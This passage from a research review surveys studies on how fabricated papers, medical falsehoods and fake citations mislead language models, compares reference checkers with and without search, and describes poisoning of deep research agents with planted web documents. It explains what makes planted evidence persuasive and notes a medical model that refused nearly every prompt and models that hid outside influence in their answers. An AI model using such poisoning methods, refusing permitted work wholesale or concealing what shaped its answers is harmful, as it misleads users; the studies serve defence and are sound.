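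Misleading sources hurt Qwen3's accuracy more when it was asked to reason step by step. For facts with a weak background, they lowered its accuracy by 24 points when it answered directly, 40 when it reasoned first, and 15 when it got a second turn to reconsider. Reconsidering can help when the model already has the right answer to return to. Most fabricated papers report something the model has never heard of, such as the results of an unfamiliar trial, so it has no such answer.

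### Medical falsehoods in a doctor's style

The style of a text can also imply a source. In February 2026 Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested whether models accept false medical statements. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the study covered 20 models, and Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that they answered more than 3.4 million prompts. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, where the team works, gives nine models and more than a million prompts, perhaps from an earlier version of the study.

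The team took real hospital discharge notes and added one false recommendation to each, such as advice to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. They also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by doctors. According to Dennstädt, the models accepted the false statement in 46% of the discharge notes but 9% of the Reddit posts.

Style may not explain all of that difference. The Reddit posts contained common myths, which models have probably seen refuted many times, whereas the recommendations in the notes were made up for the study. A single false line among many true ones is also easier to miss than a post that consists of a myth.

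Omar and colleagues also varied the rhetoric, which isolates the effect of presentation better. They wrapped the false statements in ten kinds of fallacious argument, most of which made the models less likely to accept them. An appeal to popularity, for instance, reduced acceptance by almost 20 percentage points. But the models accepted more false statements when told that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed them, or that ignoring them could have serious consequences. A forger who writes like a doctor and cites senior colleagues is therefore using the only style of persuasion that worked in both tests.

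Acceptance varied widely between models. GPT-4o, from 2024, accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while the small model Gemma-3-4b-it accepted more than 60%. Some models with specialised medical training did worse than general ones. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt.

### Why a bare answer can outweigh evidence

Pradhan and Goley found that a bare claim had little influence and that adding details of the method made it more persuasive. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (September 2026), Linzmayer and Elhadad seem to have found the reverse. They built on MedMisBench, a June 2026 benchmark which showed that fabricated clinical evidence can make models abandon correct answers. To each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions, they added one sentence supporting a wrong option. In one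 version, the sentence was a fabricated clinical claim, such as a false statement about how a segment of the liver drains. In the other, it only named the same option as correct, as in "The correct answer is D."

| Model | Chose that option with nothing added | With fabricated evidence | With a bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12% | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 43% | 62% |
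| GPT-5.4 | 5% | 21% | 49% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 78% to 65% with the fabricated evidence and to 44% with the bare answer. Pradhan and Goley tested the same model and found that it followed the analyst much more when the message described a method, so a difference between models cannot explain the conflicting results.

The two studies made different comparisons. Pradhan and Goley kept the analyst's answer in every message and added evidence to it, while Linzmayer and Elhadad gave either the evidence or the answer, never both. A model that read the false claim about the liver still had to work out which option it supported, a step that wasn't needed when the model was given the answer. Both results could therefore be true. An answer alone may influence a model more than evidence alone, and the two together may influence it more than either. Linzmayer and Elhadad did not test the combination,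 but a fabricated paper presents both, since it has results and a conclusion.

The source of an answer also matters. Adding "The correct answer is D" to the end of an exam question and crediting it to a clinical guideline made GPT-5.4 choose that option 71 percentage points more often. With the patient as the source, the increase was 4 points. With no source, the sentence looks like a line from the answer key, and the increase was 53 points. The three groups had different questions, but the differences were hardly enough to explain so wide a gap. The bare claim in Pradhan and Goley's chat came from one analyst whom three other sources contradicted, which is closer to the patient's position than to the guideline's.

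Finally, a model can test some kinds of evidence against what it knows. A false statement about anatomy may conflict with its training data, but a statement about a company's sales records cannot. Linzmayer and Elhadad found some support for this in 40 reasoning traces in which the DeepSeek model adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the added sentence. The fabricated evidence typically took effect about a third of the way through the trace, which left the model more time to reject it than the bare answer, which took effect nearly three-quarters of the way through. However, there were no traces without an added sentence for comparison, so the later shift may just reflect when models normally commit to an answer. The data in a fabricated paper are more like the sales records than the anatomy, since they describe events that are not in the model's training data.

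Readers often could not have told from the final answer that anything had influenced it. In a subset of 1,153 questions, GPT-5.4 did not mention the bare answer it had been given in 87% of its responses, and 61% of those responses adopted that answer. It did not mention fabricated evidence in 52% of responses, but only 2% of those adopted the wrong option. Linzmayer and Elhadad then had a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, look for signs of outside influence, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unaffected answers. When it read the responses, it caught at most 32% of the misled answers. When it read the reasoning traces of gpt-oss-120b, it caught 46%, or 78% if it also had a description of what to look for, though the team had written that description using the same data.

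## Experiments comparing reference checks from memory and with search

References are the easiest credibility marker to verify, because a cited work either exists or it doesn't. Researchers can also easily produce fake references and know exactly which ones are fake. For these reasons, the most direct comparisons between models judging from memory and models using search have tested references. Search usually helps a model find more of the fakes. Whether it also makes the model flag more genuine references depends largely on what the model does when a search finds nothing.

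### Asking a model the same question several times

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested models working from memory alone. They asked six models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and three versions of Llama 2, to list existing works on 200 computer science topics, producing 1,000 titles per model. They then searched Bing for each exact title and counted it as invented if nothing came up. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the Bing results on at least 99. Based on the Bing searches, GPT-4 had invented 47% of its titles and ChatGPT 60%.

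The team then questioned each model about its own titles, directly and indirectly. For the direct test, they asked the model ten times whether the work exists and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. For the indirect test, they asked in three separate sessions who wrote the work, had the same model estimate how much each pair of author lists overlapped, and averaged the estimates. The idea comes from police work, where detectives interview witnesses separately and ask open questions.

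One of their examples is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". In one session the model named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai as the authors, and in another it named Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff. The lists share no names, so the overlap is 0%.

If a model names different authors for the same title in different sessions, that is a sign that the paper is invented. When a real paper appears often in the training data, its title usually appears alongside the same authors, so those names are by far the most probable answer every time. An invented title has no particular names associated with it, so many researchers in the field are about equally probable, and random sampling picks different ones in each session. Asking directly whether the paper exists reveals less, because a model can answer "yes" every time if the title is plausible.

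For GPT-4, the best direct question gave an AUROC of 0.887 and the indirect question 0.878. The indirect question worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and averaging both kinds of score worked best for every model. Neither kind of question worked well for GPT-3 or the smaller Llama models.

The method fails when a model is consistently wrong. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times attributed it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. A forger who slightly altered a famous title could get the same result. The method also sometimes flags real titles as fabricated, because a model may recognise a title without being able to recall who wrote it.

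The test was also easier than checking someone else's reference list, which would include many obscure works the model could not recall. Each model judged titles it had produced itself, so the genuine ones were works it remembered well enough to name. Agrawal and colleagues called their method impractically expensive and accepted that a publication index would detect fakes more accurately.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. Ten models generated 69,557 citations, and Naser searched for each one in three indexes. Of the citations that a model gave in only one of three runs of the same prompt, 28.6% matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. Agreement between models was even more informative, with a match rate of 16.5% for works that only one model cited and 95.6% for works that three or more cited. These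 filters are useful to someone who has asked chatbots for sources, but a finished reference list has no repeated runs to compare.

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of the citation, with features such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. It had an AUROC of 0.876, or 0.834 on average for models left out of its training. That is surprisingly high for a program with no information about the literature, but Naser applied the label "hallucinated" too broadly. Of the citations with that label, 58% came close to matching an indexed paper. When a model with web search checked 75 of these near matches, it confirmed 71 as real. The classifier may therefore have learned largely to recognise real papers cited with careless errors.

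### A direct comparison on physics citations

In *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with and without search. They took 982 citations of real works from nine areas of physics, left 356 unchanged and had GPT-4o-mini alter the rest. In 300 it changed details such as an author's name, the year or an identifier, but the real paper was still recognisable. It turned the other 326 into citations of papers that do not exist. Each model had to sort the citations into these three classes. The team used 190 citations to tune its own program, then tested the program and the models on the other 792 in April 2026.

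The table gives macro-F1 on the test set, for models that received instructions but no worked examples.

| System | From memory | With web search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.7 | 73.1 | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.7 | 81.2 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.1 | 78.3 | 23.2 |
| CITECHECK, full pipeline | – | 88.7 | – |

Search helped every model, especially the weakest one. Without search, adding 27 worked examples to the instructions raised the scores by only 5 to 7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with both search and examples scored 82.9, the best result apart from the full pipeline.

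The F1 for each class shows where memory fell short.

| System | Unchanged | Details altered | Wholly invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, memory | 56.1 | 52.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5.4, search | 73.0 | 61.8 | 83.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, memory | 65.7 | 58.2 | 82.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, search | 77.5 | 74.3 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, memory | 55.6 | 45.8 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, search | 75.0 | 70.1 | 90.0 |
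| CITECHECK, full pipeline | 86.1 | 81.7 | 98.3 |

From memory, the models were fairly good at recognising wholly invented references, and search improved GPT-5.4's score on these by only 4 points. They were much worse at telling a correct citation from one with altered details. An altered citation may differ from the correct one by a single digit in an identifier, and a model can learn a lot about a paper without memorising its identifier.

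### Following one invented citation through the pipeline

One of the real citations was to a paper on dark energy by Bean and Melchiorri. GPT-4o-mini turned it into "Temporal Dynamics of Quantum Gravitational Waves Using the HelioTrace Method", by Farnsworth and Qanzar, dated 2016, with a link to the preprint server arXiv. The pipeline would process it as follows:

1. A parser splits the citation into title, authors, year and identifiers. It uses fixed rules, and a language model takes over if the rules fail.
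2. The program looks up the arXiv identifier, then searches for the title in Crossref and in two free indexes of papers, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex.
3. It compares the title with the closest one from each source and rejects any that fall below a minimum similarity.
4. If no index has a good match, GPT-5.4 searches the web.
5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the citation with the best candidate and gives a score from 0 for no relation to 10 for a perfect match.
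6. The program converts the score into a class. A score below 1.25 means that the citation is invented, 7.25 or more means that it is correct, and anything in between means that its details are wrong.

The similarity in the third step depends on how many single-character edits would turn one title into the other:

similarity = (1 − edits / length of the longer title) × 100

Suppose the closest real title were "Temporal Dynamics of Gravitational Waves", which is made up for this example. Deleting 36 of the 76 characters in the HelioTrace title gives this shorter title, so the similarity is (1 − 36/76) × 100, or 53. The checker in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) requires a similarity of 90, which allows a difference of a word or two in a long title.

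If the web search also failed, the pipeline would have no candidate paper, which would suggest that the cited work is invented. But the pipeline often finds a real paper for an invented citation. It found nothing for only 195 of the 982 citations, so it must have found a paper for at least 131 of the 326 invented ones. The comparison in the fifth step then has to show that this paper is not the one cited. In the HelioTrace case, the authors, year and subject would all differ from those in the citation, which should give a score of 0 or 1.

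A forger could also attach a real paper's link to an invented title. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes gave the working link too much weight, so the team added a second check for cases where the link works but the titles differ. Without this check, macro-F1 fell from 88.7 to 84.7. Without the web search in the fourth step, it fell to 81.7, about what Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored with ordinary web search. The indexes alone therefore do not explain the pipeline's lead.

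### What the physics test favours

Khajavi and colleagues built both the pipeline and the test, and they tuned the two thresholds on citations from the same collection, while the plain models had no such tuning. The lower threshold may also be too specific to this test. Under the scoring instructions, a 2 or 3 means that a citation is heavily corrupted or describes a different paper, but the pipeline treats those scores as only an error in the details. That works if nearly every fake scores 0 or 1, but subtler fakes might score higher.

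The fakes contained clues that a model could use without search. The team told GPT-4o-mini to include at least one made-up name, such as HelioTrace, in each invented title. The two invented citations printed in the paper also have impossible arXiv identifiers. Both combine a subject prefix, which arXiv stopped using for new papers in 2007, with a four-digit number, although arXiv has used five digits since 2015. A model that knew the format could reject them without knowing the literature. Fakes made by a newer model, or by a person who copied a real identifier, would contain fewer clues.

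The choice of papers also made checking from memory easier. Half of the works date from 2020 or earlier, well before the models' training cutoffs, and 85% of the citations point to arXiv, whose papers are free to read and easy to index. Models checking from memory would probably do worse on recent work, and an index would be less useful in a field with many books, reports or small journals.

Some of the labels may be wrong too. The citation of the dark-energy paper gave the year as 2009 before GPT-4o-mini altered it, but the paper's arXiv identifier dates from October 2001. If any of the unchanged citations contain similar errors, a checker that correctly flagged them would lose marks. This would affect the scores for correct and altered citations much more than those for invented ones.

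### Fakes that had passed peer review

Neralla and colleagues tested their checker on 100 references that GPTZero, a detection company, had found in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed as fabricated. The checker labelled 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partially supported and six as verified. It therefore caught 94% if "partially supported" counts as a detection, and 66% if only "likely hallucinated" does.

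It scores each citation against its closest match in Semantic Scholar, with each similarity on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

A reference that scores 80 or more counts as verified, and one that scores below 60 counts as likely hallucinated. The fake titles were often close to real ones, with an average similarity of 62. The authors' names were a clearer sign of a fake, with an average similarity of 8. Yet the formula gives the title more than twice as much weight as the authors.

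This weighting explains some of the six misses. In two of them, the title matched a real paper exactly but only a third of the listed authors did, and the program could not find a journal name in the citation. It uses the title score in place of a missing field, so the total was 0.60 × 100 + 0.25 × 33.3 + 0.15 × 100, or 83.3. Two others had no readable author list, so their scores depended almost entirely on their titles. Giving more weight to the authors, or not verifying a citation without them, would probably catch most of these, but not the fake whose title and authors all matched a real paper.

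All 100 references were fake, so the test could not measure how often the checker wrongly flags real ones. A program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The checker also searches only one index. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a similar checker that queries Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which should reduce the number of real works it fails to find. However, Neralla and colleagues point out that its developer published no detection rate.

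### When looking things up adds false alarms

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured both kinds of error. It used a collection of 2,526 references, some genuine and others with faults of 14 kinds, from placeholder authors to titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. The genuine references are mostly to machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023. The table gives results for the main set of 1,119 references, and its last column shows what the same error rates would produce in a list where 2% of the references are fake.

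| System | Fakes flagged | Genuine references flagged | Share of flags correct at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, memory | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, memory | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, memory | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4, memory | 77% | 23% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1, memory | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, memory | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1, database lookups | 97% | 48% | 4% |
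| Claude Sonnet 4.6, optional checking tool | 99% | 43% | 4% |
| Checking tool first, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

Database lookups helped GPT-5.1 find more fakes but also raised its false positive rate, so its flags were no more reliable than before. Claude Sonnet 4.6's flags became less reliable. In May 2026, when the team tested it with the lookup tool, its false positive rate was 12.7% from memory and more than three times as high with the tool.

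Kim and colleagues traced the problem to the models' tendency to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing, even when another database might have had the paper. Each database covers only part of the literature, so real papers are often missing from one of them.

The combination in the last row avoids most of these errors by dividing the work. A rule-based program first marks each reference as verified, hallucinated or uncertain. The language model then checks only the uncertain ones, with up to five lookups for each. The team developed the program alongside the test, so they treat the result as an upper limit on how well such a system could do elsewhere.

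Even this system would wrongly flag at least one reference in most papers whose references are all genuine. If it wrongly flags 3.7% of genuine references and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a list of 40 is 1 − 0.963⁴⁰, or 78%. A person would still have to check the flagged references before accusing anyone.

When checking from memory, GPT-5.1 did much worse on references to recent papers. It wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references in the main set and 76% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which had later training cutoffs, wrongly flagged 12% and 7% of references to the newer papers, about the same as for older ones when the team tested both in May. They may have been better at recognising the limits of their knowledge, or may have seen those papers in training. Changing the wording of the instructions also moved a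 model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

In *CITECHECK*, search raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for unchanged citations from 65.7 to 77.5. *CITECHECK* instructed the models to treat any work they couldn't find as invented, so caution about empty search results cannot explain the difference. Search more likely helped because the models could search the whole web and most of the papers were on arXiv.

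Legal citations are a useful comparison because the gaps in the databases are known. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from US court briefs and asked models to find them. Search tools raised the share of errors GPT-5 found from 58% to 84%, and its precision from 37% to 41%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also found more errors with the tools, up from 44% to 67%, but its precision fell from 25% to 17%, so its F1 fell.

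The test contained 132 correct citations that returned no result in CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 more often looked elsewhere and confirmed 40 of them that way. The benefit of search therefore depends partly on whether a model keeps looking after the first search fails.

### Why the tests disagree

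False positive rates vary greatly between test sets. Shi and colleagues tested models on two sets, one with artificially altered references and one with references from real manuscripts. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in the first set but almost half of those in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse on the first set, where it wrongly flagged 94% of genuine references, than on the second, where it wrongly flagged 26%.

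Shi and colleagues argue that their artificial set is a good substitute for real errors, because GPTZero's detector caught 72% of the fakes in both sets. But that comparison covers only one detector and only the fakes. The results for genuine references suggest that a low false positive rate on tidy citations is weak evidence of how a model will treat untidy ones. Their own system, which searches the web and then scholarly sources, caught 95% of the fakes in the real set and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine references.

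They also noticed that models told to search did not reliably do so, and that it was hard to tell where the models' evidence came from. Results labelled "with search" may therefore include answers from memory.

This may help explain the worst result for search. In *GhostCite*, Xu and colleagues gave 13 models from late 2024 and 2025 online search and asked them to judge 50 valid references and 50 invalid ones. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The models accepted 30% of the valid references and rejected 46% of the invalid ones, so they were more likely to reject a valid reference than an invalid one. ERNIE-4.5 did best, at 56%, but only because it rejected nearly everything.

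A model with no useful information would score about 50%, so something about these references must have misled the models. The team took them from an audit of published papers, in which 1,301 valid references failed an automatic check before people confirmed them by hand. If the 50 valid references came from that group, they would have been unusually hard to find. The invalid ones were convincing enough to appear in published papers. The result shows that models can do badly on difficult cases, but it is weak evidence of how they would do on ordinary reference lists.

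The same audit shows that an index-based checker can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. The program flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million references, and human reviewers found that only 739 (29%) of those flagged were invalid. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes real but unindexed works as a continuing problem for such tools. An index check can also miss fakes. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a first automatic pass over AI survey papers flagged mostly real works and missed most of the fabricated ones.

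### What a passed check leaves open

A checker must also decide what counts as a fake, because a reference to a real paper with the wrong journal could be a typing error or a hallucination. When Kim and colleagues stopped counting such references as hallucinated, the ranking of their systems changed, and the rule-based program did better alone than combined with a language model. For someone trying to detect a fabricated paper, a wrong page number matters much less than a work that does not exist.

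An accurate reference may still not support the sentence that cites it. Most of these checkers compare only bibliographic details, without opening the cited work. Liu and colleagues included real court decisions that did not say what the brief claimed. GPT-5 with search tools found 83% of these, but it had to obtain and read the decisions. About 20% of the opinions that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Checkers of academic papers would face similar gaps because many articles are behind paywalls.

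A forger can also avoid the problem by citing only real works, which software for honest authors makes easy. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 real computer science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". With ordinary web search, the model produced a fully correct reference for 28% of them and failed to find 30%. When it could search DBLP, an index of computer science papers, and a program copied the records directly, 83% were fully correct. The program prevents the model from altering names or inventing page numbers.

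Forgers can also run the free checkers on their own manuscripts and replace any references that fail. Several invented references are a good reason to examine the rest of a paper, but finding none is weak evidence that anyone did the research. For example, replacing the four non-existent works cited in the invented neurosurgical trial of 2023, which had no real patients, would have taken minutes.

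## Experiments in which search returns fabricated documents

The reference checkers in the previous section mostly searched publication indexes, which a forger cannot easily change. A deep research agent searches the open web, so its results may include a fabricated document. In that case, searching helps only if the agent checks the document against reliable sources instead of accepting it as evidence.

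### How MisKnow-Agent works

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how often agents fail to do this. Their program, MisKnow-Agent, generates misleading documents. They took 100 questions from DeepResearch Bench, an existing test of research agents, and had DeepSeek-V4 Pro invent one false conclusion for each. The model also invented 15 institutions per question, five each of high, medium and low authority. It then wrote up the conclusion for each institution as an academic paper, a news article, a blog and a social media post. This produced 6,000 candidate documents, of which 5,933 passed checks by other models and by people.

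One question is how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false conclusion is that a chemistry program called Gaussian 23 has a new keyword that solves the problem, improves accuracy by at least 17.3% and is already standard in 92% of research groups in the field. The paper version has an abstract and a benchmark of 100 systems, and it cites a supposed review in *Nature Catalysis*. The invented institutions behind the claim include the "MIT Quantum Simulation Center".

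The team mixed these documents into ordinary web search results inside isolated copies of two open-source research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker. The documents were never put online. Each system ran with three models (DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro), giving six configurations.

The outcome is the false-conclusion adoption rate:

adoption rate = reports that adopt the false conclusion / valid completed reports

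A report counts as adopting the conclusion only if it endorses the conclusion as its own answer. Quoting it, attributing it to a source, calling it uncertain or refuting it does not count. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored the reports, and it agreed with two human annotators' final labels 99.7% of the time on a sample of 300.

### What raised the adoption rate

The table gives the mean rate for the six open configurations and the rate for Google's Gemini Deep Research where the team tested it. Unless otherwise noted, the planted documents were up to three papers from high-authority institutions.

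| Planted documents | Open systems | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| One paper | 54.7% | 27% |
| Up to three papers | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority institutions | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority institutions | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blogs | 53.0% | 41% |
| News articles | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media posts | 37.5% | 28% |
| Present in the first search only | 40.5% | – |
| Added just before writing | 85.5% | – |

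The 0% shows that the planted documents caused the adoptions. No agent would come up with a fictional keyword and a figure of 17.3% by itself, so the other reports could contain other errors and the rate would still be 0%.

One planted document was usually enough. Adding more made little difference to the open systems, whose rate was 58.3% with five. The planted documents' position in the search results also hardly mattered, with a rate of 66.2% when they came first and 64.5% when they came last.

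Papers persuaded the agents more often than posts in all six configurations. But the papers were also much longer (1,200 to 2,000 words, versus 120 to 300) and had sections on methods and results, so the 23.5-point gap may partly reflect the amount of apparent evidence. The comparison of institutions is better controlled, because the team asked for equally good writing at every level and varied only the apparent publisher. A prestigious name raised the rate of persuasion by about 15 points.

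Timing had the largest effect. When the documents appeared in the first search, the agent could still find something better in later searches. When they arrived after the last search, it could not look further and adopted their conclusion in 85.5% of reports. The rate was 44.2% when the documents became available midway through, but the agent's own queries had to retrieve them, so it may never have seen them in some runs.

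An agent can also avoid a false conclusion simply by not finding the document. Zhu and colleagues separated the two possibilities:

adoption rate = share of tasks in which the agent retrieved a planted document × share of those in which it adopted the conclusion

WebThinker with Intern-S1-Pro retrieved a planted document in 72% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55% of all tasks. With Qwen3.5-397B, it retrieved one in 98% of tasks but adopted the conclusion in only 51% of those, or 50% of all tasks. Intern-S1-Pro's apparent resistance was therefore partly luck, because its searches missed the planted documents more often. Across the six configurations, agents that retrieved a planted document adopted its conclusion 51% to 81% of the time.

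The set-up for Gemini was different because the team could not alter its search results. They instead supplied the fabricated documents as local sources, like files uploaded by a user, and left online search on. A system may reasonably give a user's files more weight than a web page. It may also be more likely to write "according to the uploaded file", which would not count as adoption. The results show that Gemini can endorse a fabricated document despite having web search, but not how often it would do so if it found the document online.

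### Why the agents accepted what the verifiers had rejected

Before the experiment, five models with web search each examined every document and judged it misleading. The agents later ran on three of these five models. DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote the documents and classified all of them as misleading, but when it ran DeerFlow, it adopted their conclusions in 65% of its reports.

The verifiers' perfect score does not measure their detection rate, because Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if all five verifiers called it misleading. If any verifier judged it real, the program rewrote the document and submitted it again. The share of first drafts that the verifiers caught would be closer to a detection rate, but the team does not report it. The team also gave the verifiers no genuine documents, so a verifier that rejected everything would have passed. The instructions favored rejection, since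 verifiers had to call a document misleading if they could find no support for its central claim.

The contrast is still informative, because the agents were failing on documents that the same models could recognise as fabricated when acting as verifiers. The verifiers only had to judge whether one document's central claim was real, while the agents had to write a report from many documents. The verifiers also searched the live web, which did not contain the planted documents. An agent that searched for confirmation could find the same document again, or another with the same false conclusion under a different institution's name.

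Pradhan and Goley saw a similar gap between reviewing a claim alone and using it among other sources. A later experiment suggests that changing the task can cause this gap even when the evidence stays the same. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave models five web pages about an invented fact, such as the founding date of a fictional town. All five pages traced back to one unreliable source, such as an anonymous forum poster who admitted to guessing. GPT-4o recognised the problem in 97 of 100 cases when asked directly about the sourcing, but presented the fact as established in 72 when asked only to answer the question from the pages.

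### Similar failures in other tests

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) found the same weakness in older models. They generated four fictional worlds with a total of 15,476 articles and asked questions that no model could answer from memory. In half the runs, they put one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. The models could search without limit, but GPT-5 averaged only 6.6 tool calls per question with the false article, compared with 6.5 without it. It also stayed confident in its wrong answers. People using the same search tool got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it, which shows that the truthful articles contained enough information to answer the questions, although the sample was small and covered only one world.

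In *DRNOISE* (2026), the false document contradicts records rather than other articles. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No truthful document names the supplier, so the agent has to combine certificates, schedules and arrival logs. The test adds one short trade review that names the wrong company. Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 96% to 26%, GPT-5.4's from 82% to 16% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 89% to 1%.

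GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one truthful record in every task, but its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and it found a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. In at least two cases, it gave the review's answer even though it had already retrieved a record that contradicted the review. A fabricated paper has the same advantage over genuine evidence, because its abstract states in one sentence what the real literature may support only piece by piece.

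### Defences for search agents

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. In the first, they added an instruction to the user's question for the agent to treat what it found as unverified and rely on a claim only if a primary source or several independent sources supported it. In the second, another agent running on the same model checked the finished report. This agent searched for evidence on each important claim, corrected claims that the evidence contradicted, and qualified or removed those without support.

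| Defence | Adoption rate across the three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Verification prompt | 37–57% |
| Second agent | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Combining the prompt with the second agent worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For Intern-S1-Pro, the rate with both was 62%, slightly worse than with the prompt alone (57%) or the second agent alone (58%). Zhu and colleagues point out that the second agent searched the same pool as the first, so it could find the planted documents again and accept them. It might also have restored a claim that the first agent had treated with caution. But with about 100 reports per condition, a difference of four or five reports could also be due to chance.

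Cautious instructions have limited effects on newer models too. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, for product recommendations when some of the pages promoted invented brands. With a warning, agents obtained independent evidence about the brand in 17% of runs, up from about 2% without one. Even with the warning, agents that came across an invented brand recommended it 29% of the time when the pages merely asserted its quality and 39% when they added apparent corroboration, such as certificates and user ratings. The agents looked for independent evidence equally often in both cases, so the apparent corroboration must have made them less likely to reject the brand.

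Another approach is to check claims during the research. *DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which conclusions depend on which evidence. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, the system estimates how hard it would be to undo and may block it. If later evidence contradicts an accepted conclusion, the system withdraws it and everything that depended on it alone. The team gave GPT-4o a claim at the start of its research and measured how often it avoided adopting the claim before finding independent support. The system raised that share from 48% to 77% on average. This approach fits the finding in MisKnow-Agent that early documents did less harm because the agent had time to find better ones. It would help less with a document that arrives after the last search, since no later evidence could trigger a withdrawal.

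A system can also label each claim with how well sourced it is and keep that label when it summarizes the claim. When GPT-4o in *LaunderBench* summarized the five pages and then answered from the summary alone, it presented the fact as established in 76 of 100 cases. When the summary included GPT-4o's own label for how well sourced the fact was, the number fell to 3. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 100 cases correctly, and with its labels four cheaper models accepted none of the badly sourced facts and all of the well-sourced ones in a matching set. They also followed wrong labels, accepting 159 of 164 badly sourced facts that a weaker model had labelled as independently supported. The system therefore depends on the accuracy of the labelling model, but developers can test that model on genuine and fabricated documents before relying on it.

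### When a search counts as verification

A search result, like a feature of the text, is evidence only if genuine and fabricated papers produce it at different rates. Searching for the paper's main claim often fails this test. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the search finds a supporting page for 90% of genuine claims and for every fabricated claim, because the forger has put one online. Finding support then raises the odds of fabrication by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. An agent in MisKnow-Agent that searched for the false conclusion was in much the same position.

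Pages that support a claim are stronger evidence if they are independent, meaning that none of them got the claim from another or from a shared source. Jiao and colleagues tested whether models account for this by writing every page in the same neutral style and changing only which pages cited which. GPT-5.5 accepted 4 of 100 claims when the pages had one origin and 93 when they had two. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 0 and 50, and o3 accepted 12 and 71. The other nine models accepted claims at nearly the same rate in both cases, and GPT-4o accepted every claim in both. The test pages listed their sources, but copied web pages often don't, so tracing a claim's origin would be harder in practice.

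Telling a model that reports share a source does not always help. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that the small models Llama 3.2 and phi4 counted the reports and ignored a note saying the reports had one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed such a note even when it was wrong, and so rejected true news. Two websites may also be easier to influence than they look, because agents often rely on the same few pages that anyone can edit, as *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found. Independent sources can also repeat the same error.

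Primary records are better evidence than more summaries, because summaries should be based on them. *DRNOISE* measured how much GPT-5.4 gained from consulting primary records.

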